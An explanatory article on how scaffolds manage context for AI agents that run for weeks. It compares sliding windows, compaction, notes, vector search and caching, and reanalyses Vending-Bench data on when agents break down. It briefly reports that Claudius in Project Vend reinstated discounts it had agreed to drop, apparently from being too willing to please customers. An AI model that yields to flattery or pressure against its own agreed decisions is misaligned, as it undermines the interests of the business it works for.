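# Memory, notes and context management in AI agents that run for weeks

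## Why can an agent not simply keep everything it has done in view?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Since 2025, companies and researchers have run such agents for weeks and months to manage small shops or pursue open-ended projects on the internet. An agent working that long produces far more text than its model can take in at once, so the software around the model, called its scaffold or harness, has to select what the model reads at each step, what is saved in notes and what is dropped. Engineers call this context engineering. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it as choosing what goes into a limited space from a supply of information that keeps changing as the agent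 works.

### What the model sees

The model itself keeps nothing between one call and the next. Training fixes its general knowledge, and no later conversation or completed purchase changes it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, written for programmers who build on Claude, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the programmer sends the whole conversation again with each request. The programmer can insert replies that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from them because it has no other record to check them against. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation so that each request carries only the new messages, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Even with this option, the model works only from the text that the server supplies.

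An agent can use only the parts of its past that the scaffold includes in the next prompt. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes the loop for a group of agents that operate ordinary computers. The prompt opens with instructions and a list of tools, followed by the agent's own notes and then the most recent events: messages from other agents, its latest actions and the thoughts it wrote while taking them. The model replies with a tool call, such as a click at certain coordinates. A server performs the click and sends a new prompt that includes a screenshot of the result. The model has no access to something the agent did last month unless the prompt mentions it or the agent looks it up.

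Models read and write text in tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about three quarters of an English word per token, although different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and lists several 2026 models with windows of 1 million tokens, or around 750,000 words. A scaffold can set a lower limit than the model's own.

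The word "memory" causes some confusion because researchers use it both for the context window and for the notes an agent keeps outside it. The notes are external memory, which the agent can write to and read from. They can be files, databases or a scratchpad, which is a simple free-text page. The agent's history is everything it has read, written and done since the run began, whether or not it can still see it.

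### Four long experiments

Much of the evidence on how agents perform over long runs comes from four experiments. All four test coherence, the ability to keep acting in ways that fit the goal, the facts and the agent's earlier decisions. A breakdown is a lasting loss of coherence, in which the agent repeats itself in a loop, never corrects a false belief or gives up the task.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tries to measure coherence separately from skill by using a long job made of easy parts. In its simulation, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine filled. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Similar tests have followed. *AutoVend* (2026), itself one of them, lists simulations of online stores and a supermarket alongside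 Vending-Bench and its successor, Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year.

Project Vend moved the vending business from simulation to the real world in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and customers who wrote to it on Slack. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, set it up in about three days from almost the same code as Vending-Bench, the two founders recalled in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview.

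Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized store in San Francisco, in April 2026. The agent in charge, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people serve customers and fill the shelves. Those people are formally employees of Andon Labs (Fortune, 2026).

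In the AI Village, a charity has run a group of agents every weekday since 1 April 2025. The group began with four agents and now has more than 15, each with its own computer, email account and internet access. They usually receive a new goal each Monday, such as organising an event, and now work on it for four hours a day, longer than in the early months.

Project Vend, Andon Market and the AI Village last weeks or months in real time. A Vending-Bench run takes 5 to 10 hours, during which months may pass in the simulation; OpenAI's o3-mini reached day 222. A simulated month also contains much less activity than a real one, since the agent can skip to the next morning with a single command.

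### Tokens processed and length of history

Most Vending-Bench runs consumed around 25 million tokens, but most of those tokens were the same text read repeatedly. In most of the experiments, the scaffold showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, about 22,500 words. Dividing the first figure by the second gives more than 800 windows, which overstates how much material the agent went through and lost sight of.

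The 2,000 messages include both the model's turns and the replies it received, so a full run involved roughly 1,000 calls to the model. At each call, the model reread the entire window. Once the window was full, that meant 30,000 tokens per call, nearly all of them repeated from the previous call. A thousand such calls would total 30 million tokens, but the early calls were shorter because the window was still filling, which brings the total down to about the figure Backlund and Petersson report.

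Their averages also permit a rough estimate of the history itself. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model in the test, the window filled on day 51. Sales stopped on day 102, which was 82.2% of the way through the run, so the average run lasted about 102 ÷ 0.822 ≈ 124 simulated days. If text built up at an even pace, the complete history was

30,000 × 124 ÷ 51 ≈ 73,000 tokens,

or very roughly 70,000. That is about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, and the model would have processed each token some 350 times on average.

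This estimate is fragile because it combines averages from five runs that went very differently and assumes that every simulated day produced the same amount of text. The agents used fewer tools as time went on, which would make the true figure lower. But an agent that has stopped working can keep writing while little simulated time passes. Sonnet's shortest run, for example, produced 1,076 messages over about 18 days. The estimate also implies fewer than 40 tokens per message, which seems low for a record full of emails and search results, so the real history was quite possibly longer. Even if it was three times as long, the model would have processed each token more than a hundred times.

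If the estimate is roughly right, a typical Sonnet history was only two or three times as long as the 30,000-token window. That limit was a setting in the scaffold. The models in the test accepted inputs of between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so the whole history might have fitted into Sonnet's own window.

A scaffold could perhaps resend the whole history at every step in a run of this size, but the number of tokens the model reads rises steeply as the run gets longer. If each step adds *a* tokens, the model reads about *a* × *n*² ÷ 2 tokens over *n* steps. With a window fixed at *W* tokens, it reads at most *W* × *n*. Using the estimate above of 73 new tokens per step and a window of 30,000 tokens, the model reads about 37 million tokens over 1,000 steps without a limit, only slightly more than the 30 million it reads at most with one. Over 10,000 steps, it reads about 3.7 billion tokens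 without a limit and at most 300 million with one.

Long inputs have become cheaper. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* set a single rate for the whole window, $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6. A single step that reads 900,000 tokens still costs $4.50, before any discount for caching, which reuses the processing of repeated text. A long enough run will also outgrow any window. In its account of the project, Anthropic explained that it gave Claudius note-taking tools because the full history of the shop would have overwhelmed the model's context window.

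### Three explanations for losing the thread

A scaffold has to leave things out because of cost and capacity, but these limits do not explain why agents break down. There are three rival explanations for that. Two concern memory, since the model may have too much text in front of it or a fact it needs may have dropped out of view. The third is that the agent misjudges facts it can see.

According to the long-input explanation, models reason worse as the text in front of them grows, even when it contains everything they need. Anthropic, in its guide to context engineering, calls this effect "context rot" and says that a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens rises. It attributes this partly to the transformer, the design underlying these models, in which every token can be related to every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so 30,000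 tokens make 900 million and a million tokens make a trillion. Models also get less training on long texts, because short ones are more common in their training data. The decline is gradual, and milder in some models than in others. Backlund favoured a version of this explanation in the podcast interview, recalling that "very filled up context windows" had crashed the models of the time. He described this as almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench. However, he and Petersson had suggested in their 2025 paper that the breakdowns did not stem from memory limits.

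On the lost-information explanation, the agent fails because a fact it needs is no longer in the window, either because it was not saved or because it was not retrieved when needed. Binksmith mentions agents in the AI Village that stop recording in their notes that they have a Twitter account, and never post again. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, at Andon Market, wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it while one worker kept arriving late. The policy was still in storage, but Luna applied it only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules.

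If long inputs are to blame, the scaffold should show the model less, but if lost information is to blame, it should show more, or make the notes better and easier to find. The two explanations also differ on when trouble should start. The first Vending-Bench used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text arrives, so the input stopped growing once the window was full. Damage from long input should therefore build up while the window is filling and get no worse afterwards. Damage from lost information can begin only once the window is full, because nothing has dropped out before then. Backlund and Petersson relied on this difference when they compared the day the window filled with the day sales stopped.

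Memory may not be the main cause of an agent's failures. An agent may have the relevant fact in plain view, in a short and recent message, and misjudge it. The typical Vending-Bench failure that Backlund and Petersson describe began when the agent read the expected delivery date in a confirmation email and assumed the goods had arrived as soon as that morning came. When its attempt to restock failed, it treated this as a crisis, although it only had to wait. A larger context window or better notes would not obviously have prevented the first mistake, though either might have affected how long the agent persisted in it. If misjudgement is the main cause, the remedy is a model with better judgement, or procedures that make the agent check before it acts.

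Individual incidents are often hard to attribute to one cause. During Project Vend, an employee pointed out to Claudius that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all its customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius agreed, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, and was offering them again within days. The decision may have dropped out of the context window, or it may have still been there but gone unused among all the other text. It is just as possible that Claudius was aware of the decision and gave in to the next customer who asked, which would fit Anthropic's suspicion that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please.

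## What does each way of managing context keep, and what does it lose?

Suppose an agent runs a vending machine like the one in Vending-Bench. On day 3 it emails a supplier to order 60 cans of soda. The supplier replies with an account number, 4471, which the agent must quote in every order, and says it expects to deliver on day 8. A second email will confirm the arrival. On day 8 the agent should treat the cans as due but not necessarily delivered. On day 60 it reorders, so it needs the account number, and it should not still be waiting for the first delivery.

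Some methods automatically keep these facts in the agent's context. Others work only if the agent wrote the facts down on day 3, or if it looks them up later.

### Dropping old text

A sliding window is the simplest method:

```
repeat:
    prompt  = instructions + last 30,000 tokens of history
    action  = model(prompt)
    history = history + action + result of action
```

A sliding window drops text purely by age, so nobody has to judge what matters. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs of Vending-Bench, the window took 51 simulated days to fill, or about 590 tokens per day. At that pace, the supplier's full email is still in the window on day 8. By day 60 the window reaches back only to about day 9, so the order, the account number and the delivery are all gone. A fact stays in the window if the agent keeps using it. For example, if the agent reorders every two weeks and quotes the account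 number each time, the number stays indefinitely without any notes.

A scaffold can also drop text by type. Tool results such as web pages, files and stock lists take up a lot of room, and the agent rarely needs them again once it has acted on them. Anthropic's guide *Context editing* describes a feature that clears them. When the prompt passes a set length, 100,000 tokens by default, the server replaces the oldest results with a placeholder and keeps the three most recent tool uses intact. The agent's own tool calls stay unless the programmer opts to clear them too.

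In the example, the order is a tool call, and the supplier's reply is a tool result the agent got by opening its inbox. After clearing, the agent can still see that it ordered 60 cans on day 3 and read a reply, but the account number is gone. A placeholder shows where the reply was, so the agent can open the email again if the mailbox still has it, whereas a sliding window leaves no placeholder. At Vending-Bench's slow pace, clearing would not start until about day 170 under the default limit, so a programmer who wanted it to start by day 60 would have to set the limit much lower.

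Clearing cannot keep a context short forever, because the calls and the agent's own text still pile up. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) therefore combined clearing with summaries when they compared five ways of shortening an agent's context in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces the history with a summary, usually written by the same model that does the work:

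```
if length(context) > limit:
    summary = model(context + "Summarise your work so far")
    context = instructions + summary
```

The agent typically pauses while the summary is written. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that a summary can in principle keep information based on its meaning rather than its position in the history. For example, it could keep an account number from day 3 and drop yesterday's small talk with a customer.

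In an example from an Anthropic guide, compaction shrinks a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000. The standard prompt for the summary lists what to include: the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and anything else worth preserving, such as promises to the user. An order due on day 8 fits under next steps, so the agent will probably still know about it that morning. The account number is more likely to be lost, because the agent only needs it when placing an order. Running a shop requires both precise recall of early details and exact state across many variables, and in the same guide Anthropic advises against compaction for tasks that need either.

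*Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that summarising depends on what the model happens to select as important at that moment, and that errors can't be detected from the shortened context alone. If the summary records the cans as received when they are only due, the agent no longer has the email that would correct the mistake.

What an agent loses also depends on when it compacts its context. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that compacts only near the context limit spends many steps reading stale or mistaken text first. One that compacts at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a subtask and erase something it still needs. For example, a summary written after the agent places an order but before the supplier replies might leave out why the agent was expecting an email.

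### The arithmetic of repeated summaries

The second summary of a long run is partly a summary of the first, and so on. If a fact survives each rewrite with probability *p*, and the rewrites are independent, it survives *k* of them with probability

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᵏ.

Suppose the shop is busy enough to compact its context every third day. By day 8 the account number has gone through two summaries, and with *p* = 0.95 it has a 90% chance of surviving both. By day 60 it has gone through about 20, and the chance falls to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Over that many summaries, small differences in *p* have a large effect. The chance is 0.82 for *p* = 0.99 and 0.12 for *p* = 0.90.

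Real losses do not follow this formula, because some facts are more likely to survive than others and the same model tends to make the same choices each time. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, stated only in the first message. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept the same share of what remained, less than a tenth of one rule would have been left after ten summaries, but the agents still had about one. From the first summary to the tenth, the loss averaged only about 7% per rewrite.

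This is partly because these averages combine very different models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that tend to drop rules have lost most of them after the first rewrite, so the rules that remain are disproportionately in summaries by models that tend to keep them. The figure for the thirtieth summary also comes from few runs.

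Summaries also lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. Salle and colleagues studied 269 instructions that people had given to coding agents before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the shop, a summary would probably keep "order 60 cans" more reliably than "do not restock until the second email arrives", although the second instruction would have prevented the typical Vending-Bench failure.

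One bad summary can also remove several facts at once, such as the account number, the supplier's address and the open order. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens may produce a short and inconsistent summary. The agent can recover a lost fact if it happens to reread the original email.

### Resets and handover notes

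With a reset, the scaffold discards the context and starts the model again with its instructions and a handover note:

```
during a session:  model updates the handover note
next session:      context = instructions + handover note
```

A compaction summary comes from one pass over the context, whereas the agent can write a handover note gradually, while the details are fresh, and correct it as things change. But it has to write the note before the reset, which may come without warning. Anthropic's documentation for the *Memory tool*, which lets Claude keep files between sessions, includes an instruction that the server automatically adds to the prompt. It tells Claude to assume that its context might disappear at any moment, along with any progress it has not recorded.

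For software projects, the same documentation recommends a progress log and a checklist of features. The agent creates both in its first session, then starts each later session by reading them and ends it by updating the log. It should mark a feature complete only after testing it from start to finish. A shopkeeping agent could apply the same rule to deliveries and mark the soda as received only after checking the inventory.

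If the scaffold resets the agent every night, the agent relies on its note from day 4 onwards. On day 8, it knows the cans are due only if it wrote this down on day 3 and has not deleted it. By day 60, the note should still contain the account number but no longer list the soda as pending. An outdated note can be worse than none, because an agent that does not remember receiving a delivery "expected on day 8" may think the shipment is missing. The AI Village has relied on notes and resets like these for months.

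### Notes, databases and search

Backlund and Petersson gave the agents in Vending-Bench three kinds of external memory: a scratchpad, a key-value store and a vector database. The agents could add, read and delete entries in all three.

An agent with a scratchpad might write "Soda supplier: account 4471. 60 cans due day 8." The agent can find all its notes on one page, but has to tidy the page as it grows. The agent must also remember to read the page, unless the scaffold puts the whole page into every prompt, as the AI Village does with its agents' notes.

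A key-value store files each piece of information under an exact label:

```
write("soda_supplier_account", "4471")
write("soda_order_status", "due day 8, not yet received")

read("soda_supplier_account")   → "4471"
read("drinks_account")          → nothing
```

A key-value store returns exactly what the agent stored under a label. A new value replaces the old one, so an update on day 8 leaves no outdated status behind. But to retrieve the value on day 60, the agent has to know which label it chose on day 3 or have some way to list all the labels.

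A vector database searches by meaning. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each note into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the agent's query. The database then compares the query *a* with each note *b* by their cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

and returns the notes with the highest scores. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, while the bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their direction counts. With lists of just two numbers, a query (3, 4) and a note (4, 3) score 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The same query and a note (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

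Searching by meaning, the agent could ask on day 60 how to pay the soda company and find the note about account 4471 without using any of its words. But a note can match the question closely and no longer be true. By then the database may hold a dozen order confirmations, and "soda due on day 8" and "soda arrived on day 8" could score almost the same. In *Memex(RL)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of retrieval brittle when memory is full of noisy, nearly identical fragments.

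A scaffold can also save the complete history and let the agent search it. The agent then doesn't have to predict on day 3 what will matter on day 60, because the supplier's email is still there word for word. But it does have to realise that it once had an account number and search for it. Salle and colleagues tested a version in which the scaffold copied the full history into a file before each compaction, and the summary included the file's location. In their tests, this worked no better than ordinary summaries.

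These stores are useful only if the agent consults them. The agent doesn't have to look up a reminder, because it can set one on day 3 and the scaffold will put it into the prompt on day 8. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* added a reminder system along with better note-taking tools. A reminder to "check whether the soda has arrived" would be safer than one saying "soda arrives today", which would repeat the agent's original mistake.

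### Sub-agents and branches

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent with a separate context. In Vending-Bench, the main agent cannot fill the vending machine itself, so it sends written instructions to a sub-agent that can stock products, collect cash and set prices. The main agent can ask the sub-agent afterwards what it did. The sub-agent's individual steps take up no room in the main agent's context.

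The drawback is that each agent has only the information the other passes on. If the main agent sends only "restock the soda" on the morning of day 8, the sub-agent can't tell that the cans are still on their way. If the main agent also delegated the purchase, the sub-agent might report "60 cans ordered, due day 8" and leave out the account number, which would then exist only in a context that the scaffold may discard. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, recommends giving each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task. If the output format included a field for the account number, the number would still be available on day 60, provided that the main agent saved the report.

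Some agents instead open a branch of their own work, finish a subtask there and return to the main work with a short summary. Running branches in parallel saves time, but no branch has access to the others' work, so an agent that finds the low stock in two branches could order 60 cans in each.

### Prompt caching

Cost affects which method a developer chooses. A model has to process the whole prompt into an internal working state before it writes anything. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* explains that prompt caching saves this state so that a later request with exactly the same opening can reuse it. If any part of the prompt changes, Anthropic's servers recompute everything after the change.

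According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, reading text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing to it costs 1.25 times the normal price. The cache expires after five minutes unless another request uses it, though programmers can pay more to extend this to an hour.

Caching works well with a history that only grows, because each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. A window that slides at every step removes text just after the instructions, so everything that follows shifts and the model has to process it again. The scaffold can avoid reprocessing at every step by trimming in batches, for example by letting the history grow to 30,000 tokens, cutting it to 15,000 and letting it grow again.

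The estimate of 73 new tokens per step in Vending-Bench gives a sense of the difference. At $5 per million input tokens, a full window that slides at every step costs 30,000 tokens, or $0.15, per step. With batches, about 205 steps pass between cuts, and the cost per step, in tokens at full price, is roughly:

| | Tokens at full price |
|---|---|
| Reading 22,500 cached tokens on average, at 0.1 | 2,250 |
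| Writing 73 new tokens to the cache, at 1.25 | 91 |
| Rewriting 15,000 tokens after each cut, at 1.25, spread over 205 steps | 91 |
| Total | about 2,430 |

That comes to $0.012 per step, about a twelfth as much, excluding the instructions and the model's output. Over 1,000 steps, the bill falls from $150 to about $12. A small part of the saving comes from showing the model less text on average. The whole saving depends on steps following one another quickly. If a shop agent waits an hour for its next customer, the cache will usually be empty by then.

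Cutting text in batches also changes what the agent can see. Just after a cut, a window of 15,000 tokens covers about 25 days of the simulation instead of 51, so the agent would lose the supplier's email at the first cut, around day 51. *AgentGA* (2026) describes a system of coding agents that handles this with a memory file. When the context exceeds 200,000 tokens, or after every 100 steps, the scaffold shrinks it towards 40,000. Before the scaffold drops a block of text, a model rewrites the file to include what that block contained.

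Clearing tool results also invalidates the cache, so Anthropic lets programmers set a minimum amount to clear each time. In the AI Village's prompt, the notes come before recent events, so any edit to the notes would also invalidate the cache for everything after them.

### What developers offer in 2026

Most of these methods are now standard features. Anthropic introduced context editing and its memory tool in September 2025, in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. The memory tool lets Claude view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory. The programmer's application carries out each operation and controls where the files are stored. If the programmer also uses context editing, Claude gets a warning as the prompt nears the limit, so it can copy the account number into a file before context editing removes the supplier's email.

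Anthropic also runs compaction on its servers. AWS's *Compaction*, the feature's documentation for Amazon's cloud, gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens and a minimum trigger of 50,000. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer version in which the programmer decides when to compact. This version can keep the latest exchanges word for word and write the summary while the agent keeps working.

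OpenAI also offers compaction both automatically at a chosen length and on request. Its servers return the condensed history encrypted, so a shop owner could not read it to check whether the account number was still there and would have to ask the agent. Anthropic's programming kit produces summaries in ordinary text.

According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI mostly rely on summaries when the context fills up. For agents that work across many sessions, Anthropic suggests clearing bulky results that the agent can fetch again, compacting long conversations, and using memory files for whatever has to outlast the session.

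### Training models to manage their own memory

All of the above depends on the agent saving the right things and looking them up at the right time. Developers usually encourage this with instructions, but researchers have also begun training models to do it.

Wang and colleagues' system, Memex, combines a short summary with an archive of exact text. It gives the model two extra tools. One replaces the context with a summary and a list of labels, and files selected passages under those labels. The other retrieves a passage by its label. In the shop, this might look as follows:

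```
CompressExperience(
    summary: "Soda ordered day 3, due day 8, not yet received.
              Account details: see soda_supplier_001"
    archive: soda_supplier_001 = full text of the supplier's email)

day 60:  ReadExperience("soda_supplier_001")
```

The model can archive a passage by quoting short phrases from its beginning, middle and end, and the software copies everything between them. This avoids copying errors in details like account numbers. Anything the model neither archives nor summarises is gone from its context. Wang and colleagues describe the method as compressing context without discarding evidence, but that is true only of what the model chooses to archive.

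They trained the model by reinforcement learning. It attempted each task eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. The score was

*R* = *R*(task) − *P*(context) − *P*(redundancy) − *P*(format),

where the first term rewards success and the three penalties, each between 0 and 1, discourage letting the context grow beyond 8,000 tokens, repeating a tool call when nothing has changed, and writing malformed calls. At every step the scaffold also showed the model how much of its context it had used, so that it could learn when to compress.

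On a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 24% to 86%, while the longest context in a run fell from about 16,900 tokens to 9,600. The model learned to compress about half as often and to retrieve archived text six or seven times per task instead of once. But Wang and colleagues had designed the tasks to depend on retrieval. The agent could look around each room only once, and the software cut its summaries to 300 tokens, so it had to archive the locations of objects and look them up later. The experiment shows that a model can learn to archive and retrieve information when a task requires it. A shop agent faces a harder problem, because a forgotten account number may not cause any trouble for weeks.

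Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model to reorganise an agent's notes between sessions. The agent's notes simply accumulate at first. Every few sessions, the trained model takes the new notes, together with any older ones the agent has recently looked up, and replaces them all with a smaller set. If *B* is the whole collection, *R* the notes it takes and *S* their replacements, the new collection is

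*B*\* = (*B* \ *R*) ∪ *S*.

The content of old notes in *R* is kept only if the model writes it into *S*. The model's reward depended on how well an agent performed with the new notes, and on how much worse the agent did when some of them were hidden at random, which discouraged duplicates. On simulated science tasks, agents using these notes succeeded 41% of the time, 7 percentage points more than with the best alternative, with a twelfth as many notes.

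For the shop, such a model might turn a dozen delivery emails into one useful rule that goods often arrive later in the day than the morning check. The first rewrite after day 3 could lose the account number. If it didn't, the number would be safe until the agent looked it up, because a note can be rewritten again only after it is retrieved.

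## Did breakdowns in Vending-Bench follow the context filling up?

The first Vending-Bench managed context in the simplest way, with a sliding window, so we can estimate when each agent began to lose its history. Backlund and Petersson compared that moment with the day the agent's sales stopped. They found almost no relation between the two and suggested that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Their data support a narrower conclusion, and a single model is the main reason they found so little relation.

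### The experiment of February 2025

The nine models in the test are now several generations old. Each started with $500 and had 2,000 messages to make a profit. The agents used a search engine to look for products and wholesalers, and GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the variety of products, the weather and the day of the week. Every tool call moved the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours.

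Backlund and Petersson report five runs per model with the standard 30,000-token context window. They scored each run by the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

One person also tried the task for five hours and finished with $844. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini did better on average. Sonnet averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

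| Model | Mean net worth | Day the window filled | Day sales stopped | Difference in days | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 51 | 102 | +51 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | 52 | 86 | +34 | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 33 | 35 | +2 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 57 | 71 | +14 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 9 | 15 | +6 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 32 | 8 | −24 | 13% |
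| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 47 | 50 | +3 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 50 | 65 | +15 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 111 | 25 | −86 | 16% |

Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after their context window had filled. Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days and o3-mini for another 34, but three models lasted only 2 to 6 more days. Backlund and Petersson conclude that models "generally stagnate well after their memory is full", but this is true of only four of the nine.

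### How one model changes the correlation

Backlund and Petersson report a Pearson correlation of 0.167 between the two dates. This measure is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. Let *x* be the day sales stopped and *y* the day the window filled, with averages *x̄* = 50.8 and *ȳ* = 49.1. Then

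*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

= 1,198 ÷ √(8,500 × 6,071) ≈ 0.167,

which matches the published figure.

Gemini 2.0 Pro took until day 111 to fill its window, about twice as long as any other model, but stopped selling on day 25. It contributes −1,595 to the top line of the formula, while the other eight models together contribute +2,794. Without it, the correlation is

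2,993 ÷ √(7,752 × 1,762) ≈ 0.81,

a strong relation. Leaving out Gemini 1.5 Flash instead lowers the correlation to about −0.08. With so few data points, instability of this kind is normal. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.167 among nine points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75.

Gemini 2.0 Pro's results also deserve less weight because they probably come from a single run, as the human's do. Its average and lowest net worth are both $273.70, and its average and lowest sales are both 118 units. Five separate runs would be very unlikely to match to the cent.

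Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full windows cause breakdowns. The dates when windows filled and sales stopped are both measured in simulated days, and the models used different numbers of messages per day. Three agents could all fill their windows after 400 messages and stop selling after 800, but use 10, 20 and 40 messages per simulated day. Their windows would fill on days 40, 20 and 10, and their sales would stop on days 80, 40 and 20. The correlation between these dates would be 1, entirely because the agents work at different paces.

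The last column of the table can be used to correct for run length. Sonnet's average run lasted about 124 days, so its window filled 41% of the way through and its sales stopped at 82%. When both events are measured as shares of the run, the correlation is about −0.23 for all nine models and 0.17 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. Most of the strong relation therefore seems to come from pace. This correction is rough because it combines averages from runs of very different lengths.

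Those averages hide large differences between runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a single sale. If those four count as zero, an average of 15 days means that the fifth run kept selling until about day 75, and no run was close to the average. Runs that never broke down are also assigned a day when sales stopped. For the human, that was day 67, when the session ended. Sonnet kept to a good strategy throughout its best run, so part of its 102-day average probably reflects the message limit.

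### Growing input and missing facts

Backlund and Petersson concluded from the late failures that growing input cannot be the only cause of the decline, because the input stops growing once the window is full. In their abstract, they go further and suggest that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". That is a different claim, because limited memory also makes an agent lose facts.

If missing facts cause breakdowns, the breakdowns should come after the window fills, and often well after, because an agent may not need a particular fact for weeks. Seven of the nine averages fit this order. When Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102, its window reached back only to about day 51, so it no longer contained roughly the first half of Sonnet's time in business. The failures that are evidence against growing input as the cause are also the ones we would expect if agents were losing information.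 But they are only weak evidence of lost information, because an agent can misjudge a delivery on any day, whether or not its window is full.

Late failures do not rule out damage from long input either, because a full window might make a serious mistake slightly more likely at each step rather than cause a breakdown as soon as the input reaches a critical length. The risk would then stop rising once the window filled, and agents would continue to fail at a steady rate. With a 2% risk of breakdown per simulated day, an agent would last another 50 days on average, close to Sonnet's 51.

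Lost information cannot explain why two of the models stopped selling early, because nothing had yet dropped out of their context windows. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales ended on day 8 and Gemini 2.0 Pro's on day 25. If they used tokens at an even rate, each window held only about 7,000 tokens by then. Haiku had checked for a delivery once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it.

Even with more data, the correlation could not have shown whether agents fail because the input has grown long or because facts have dropped out of it. Long input should cause failures around the time the window fills, while lost facts should cause them some time later. Under either explanation, an agent whose window fills late should tend to fail late.

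### Smaller windows did better

A larger window should help if agents break down because they lose sight of earlier facts, and hurt if they break down because they have too much text to read. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, running each size five times. Agents with larger windows did worse. The paper shows these results only as curves, without exact numbers, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

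At GPT-4o mini's average pace, a window of 10,000 tokens fills in 19 days, one of 30,000 in 57 and one of 60,000 in 114. Its average run with the standard window lasted about 97 days, so an agent with the largest window would have lost no text in a run of that length. Yet agents with the largest window did worse than those with the smallest, which would have begun losing text in the third week. Use of memory tools hardly varied with window size, so the agents with small windows did not make up for the lost text by taking more notes.

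This is the paper's best evidence that long input does harm, and it counts against lost information as the explanation. Backlund and Petersson read it as a sign that models generally do worse with more context. That reading fits poorly with the broad claim in their abstract.

A small window might also help because it removes the agent's own mistakes sooner. If GPT-4o mini wrongly wrote on day 20 that its business had failed, the statement would stay in a 30,000-token window until about day 77, but in a 10,000-token window only until about day 39. With the smaller window, the agent could recover more easily, unless it had kept repeating the claim.

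The difference could also be due to chance. Only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs with the standard window ended with more than the agent started with, so one lucky run could noticeably move a curve. When Backlund and Petersson raised the starting balance from $500 to $2,500, sales increased slightly, but they considered the runs too varied to draw a clear conclusion. The same caution should apply to the window sizes, because they tested those with the same model and the same number of runs.

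### The authors' remarks in 2026

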